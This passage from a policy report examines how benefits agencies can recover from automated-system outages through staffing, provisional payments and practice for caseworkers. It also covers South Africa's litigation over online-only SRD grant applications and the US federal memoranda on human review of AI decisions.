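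More staff help a great deal, provided they are already trained. Suppose the agency has 40 caseworkers, who can each decide up to 60 cases a month. DVA (2022), a review of claims processing at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, found that new decision-makers need at least six months' training to become fully proficient. If ten recruits decide nothing for six months, and training them uses half of their colleagues' spare time, hiring them during the crisis achieves little:

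| Change to the example | Backlog cases cleared a month | Months to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 |
| Staff have 10% spare capacity | 200 | 20 |
| Ten extra caseworkers, already trained | 1,000 | 4 |
| Ten recruits, hired when the outage begins | 200 for six months, then 1,000 | 8.8 |

Even 20% spare capacity may be optimistic. In the six months to August 2021, the Australian department was about 133 staff, or 40%, short of what it needed for incoming claims alone. With no spare capacity, an agency can't clear any backlog without taking staff from other work. Keeping ten extra caseworkers all year for a failure that may never happen would be expensive. A cheaper option is to train people in other teams and have each decide a few claims every month.

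### Holding cases, paying provisionally or granting only

While people wait, the agency can hold every case, pay provisionally, or let the software keep making favourable decisions and send the rest to staff. Suppose the 4,000 waiting cases are new claims, 80% of the claimants qualify, and the average award is £600 a month. Suppose also that a provisional payment is 70% of that, or £420, and that if the software keeps granting claims, 3% of its grants go to people who do not qualify.

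| | Hold everything | Pay provisionally | Continue only favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases left for staff | 4,000 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Time to clear them | 10 months | A little over 10 months | 2 months |
| Money that reaches eligible people late | £9.1 million | £2.7 million | About £43,000 |
| Money paid to people who do not qualify | None | £1.6 million | £58,000 a month until someone finds the errors |

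Holding cases appears to cost the agency least because claimants bear almost all of the burden. They may borrow, fall behind on rent or go without food, and back payments do not undo this.

Provisional payments lengthen the queue by about 12 days if each takes five minutes to set up, but they greatly reduce the harm of waiting. The agency may recover part of the £1.6 million, and staff can reduce the loss further by checking before they pay for a simple reason to refuse, such as an existing claim for the same benefit. The agency should tell people in the first letter that they may have to repay the money, since an unexpected debt could leave them worse off.

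An agency also needs a legal power to pay before it decides a claim. In Britain, regulation 93 of the Housing Benefit Regulations 2006 requires a council to make a reasonable payment on account to private and housing-association tenants if it cannot decide the claim within 14 days, unless the claimant has failed without good cause to provide information.

Letting the system issue only favourable decisions is impossible in an outage and unsafe if the fault affects grants, although it looks by far the cheapest option. A grant can also be too low. When the software misread Daniel's payslip, it awarded him £56.50 a week instead of £154, and a rule that allowed all grants would have allowed that one. The agency should therefore let the system issue only awards for the full amount claimed, and send partial awards to staff along with the refusals.

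For people who already receive a benefit, the equivalent of a provisional payment is to keep paying the current rate. New Zealand's ministry saved nothing by wrongly suspending people's benefits, because it still owed them the money and later paid about NZ$2.5 million in arrears. If it had kept paying everyone in the queue, the only benefit money at risk would have been payments to those who turned out not to qualify.

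### Staff who have lost practice

The calculations so far assume that trained caseworkers can still do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may no longer be able to do the task well when the machine fails.

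Bainbridge also warned that supervisors' manual skills would decline as staff were replaced. The first people to supervise an automated system usually learned to do the work by hand, and its designers benefit from that knowledge without having to teach it. Later recruits never acquire it. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because the people supervising them rarely have a reason to practise.

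A caseworker who has forgotten a rule, such as how to treat irregular earnings, usually has hours or days to look it up, which a pilot in flight does not. But looking things up is slow, and in the example above a caseworker who needs twice as long per case clears none of the backlog. Automation also changes what staff practise. If software handles the routine claims, caseworkers see mainly unusual ones and may be slow at the routine claims that reach them in an outage.

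Limited evidence from benefits offices supports the same conclusion. Australia's age-pension staff could not recalculate what their system paid, but they also had no documented rules, so lack of practice was at most part of the problem. In Allegheny County, the hotline workers who rejected many wrong scores had learned to screen calls before the tool was introduced. Neither example measures how quickly caseworkers lose a skill.

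Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. An agency could have each of its 40 caseworkers decide five ordinary claims a month from the documents, without seeing the software's result. That is 200 claims, or 2.5% of the software's monthly caseload, and about 430 hours of work. If the agency chooses the claims at random, it can also use them to check the software's accuracy. A few times a year, it could turn the software off for a day as a drill to check whether staff can find the files and forms and whether anyone still has the authority to sign a decision.

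### People the automated channel excludes

Some people need a caseworker even when the software works perfectly. A person who cannot apply online leaves no record in the system, so no alarm or audit of its decisions will reveal that they needed help.

South Africa's rules for the Social Relief of Distress grant made this a constitutional question. About 8.5 million people receive the grant, which is worth R370 a month. Applicants had to apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checked their bank accounts and government databases every month. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else.

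Two organisations challenged the rules in the Gauteng High Court and won (*Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). The court declared six regulations unconstitutional, according to a summary by the law firm Fasken (2025). The judge found that the online-only process excluded people without smartphones, computers or internet access.

NowInSA's *Court strikes down SASSA R370 SRD grant rules on irregular income* reproduces the court's order. The court added "or at the offices of the Agency" after "on the electronic platform", so people could apply in person. It also removed "not" from a regulation that barred new evidence on appeal. Under the old wording, an applicant whose loan had counted as income could appeal but could not submit a new document to explain the deposit.

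The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that about 15 million people were on the system, and that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". They said applicants could already get help from self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. They accepted that out-of-date databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that applicants could appeal and have the information corrected.

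The organisations' lawyer replied that the order gave an extra option to the minority of new applicants who could not apply online, and that everyone else could continue as before. The two sides were describing very different amounts of work. If staff spent five minutes a month on each of 15 million people, they would need 1.25 million hours every month, or about 9,600 full-time employees. If 2% of those people needed a single 30-minute appointment, the appointments would take 150,000 hours in total, or about 96 employees for one year. The 2% is an assumption, but the true share would have to be very large before in-person applications took as much staff time as checking everybody by hand.

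The Treasury also warned that the changes the organisations wanted could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. That estimate depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, so it doesn't measure the cost of taking applications at an office.

The appeal court reserved judgment, so the High Court's findings may not be final. *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* (allAfrica) reports that the government has put off a wider income-support policy until the ruling. Whatever the court decides, an office that takes some applications in person every day can expand that service much more easily when the website fails, because its staff stay in practice and its forms stay up to date.

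### The American federal rules

US federal policy proposed a general right to a human alternative in 2022 and later narrowed it. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published that October, made "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback" the last of its five principles. It said people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person where appropriate. If the system failed or made an error, or if they wanted to contest its effect on them, they should have timely access to someone who could consider the case and put it right. The document was guidance, so nobody could enforce it.

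The Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies operate, made much of this mandatory in March 2024. Its memorandum M-24-10 covered AI that affects people's rights, including AI used in decisions about government benefits. Where practicable, agencies had to give people a convenient way to opt out of the AI, and a fallback and escalation process through which a person would consider their case. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular use.

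Memorandum M-25-21 replaced these rules in April 2025, after the change of administration. It applied to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to adopt its minimum practices, which included training operators, providing human oversight, and building in a fail-safe where practicable. When appropriate, people affected by a decision were to have timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum dropped the general right to opt out, and agencies could still grant waivers.

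Under the 2025 rules, a claimant can expect a person to look at the case after a bad decision, but cannot insist that a person handle it from the start. This is a real loss for people who cannot use the automated channel, because they may never receive a decision to appeal. Neither memorandum sets a minimum number of trained staff or a maximum time to clear a backlog, so an agency could comply and still need ten months to recover from a two-week failure.

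Both memoranda apply to federal agencies and do not directly bind the states, which decide food-assistance claims. They also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The federal government uses that kind of software when it grants benefits to veterans' survivors automatically from start to finish.
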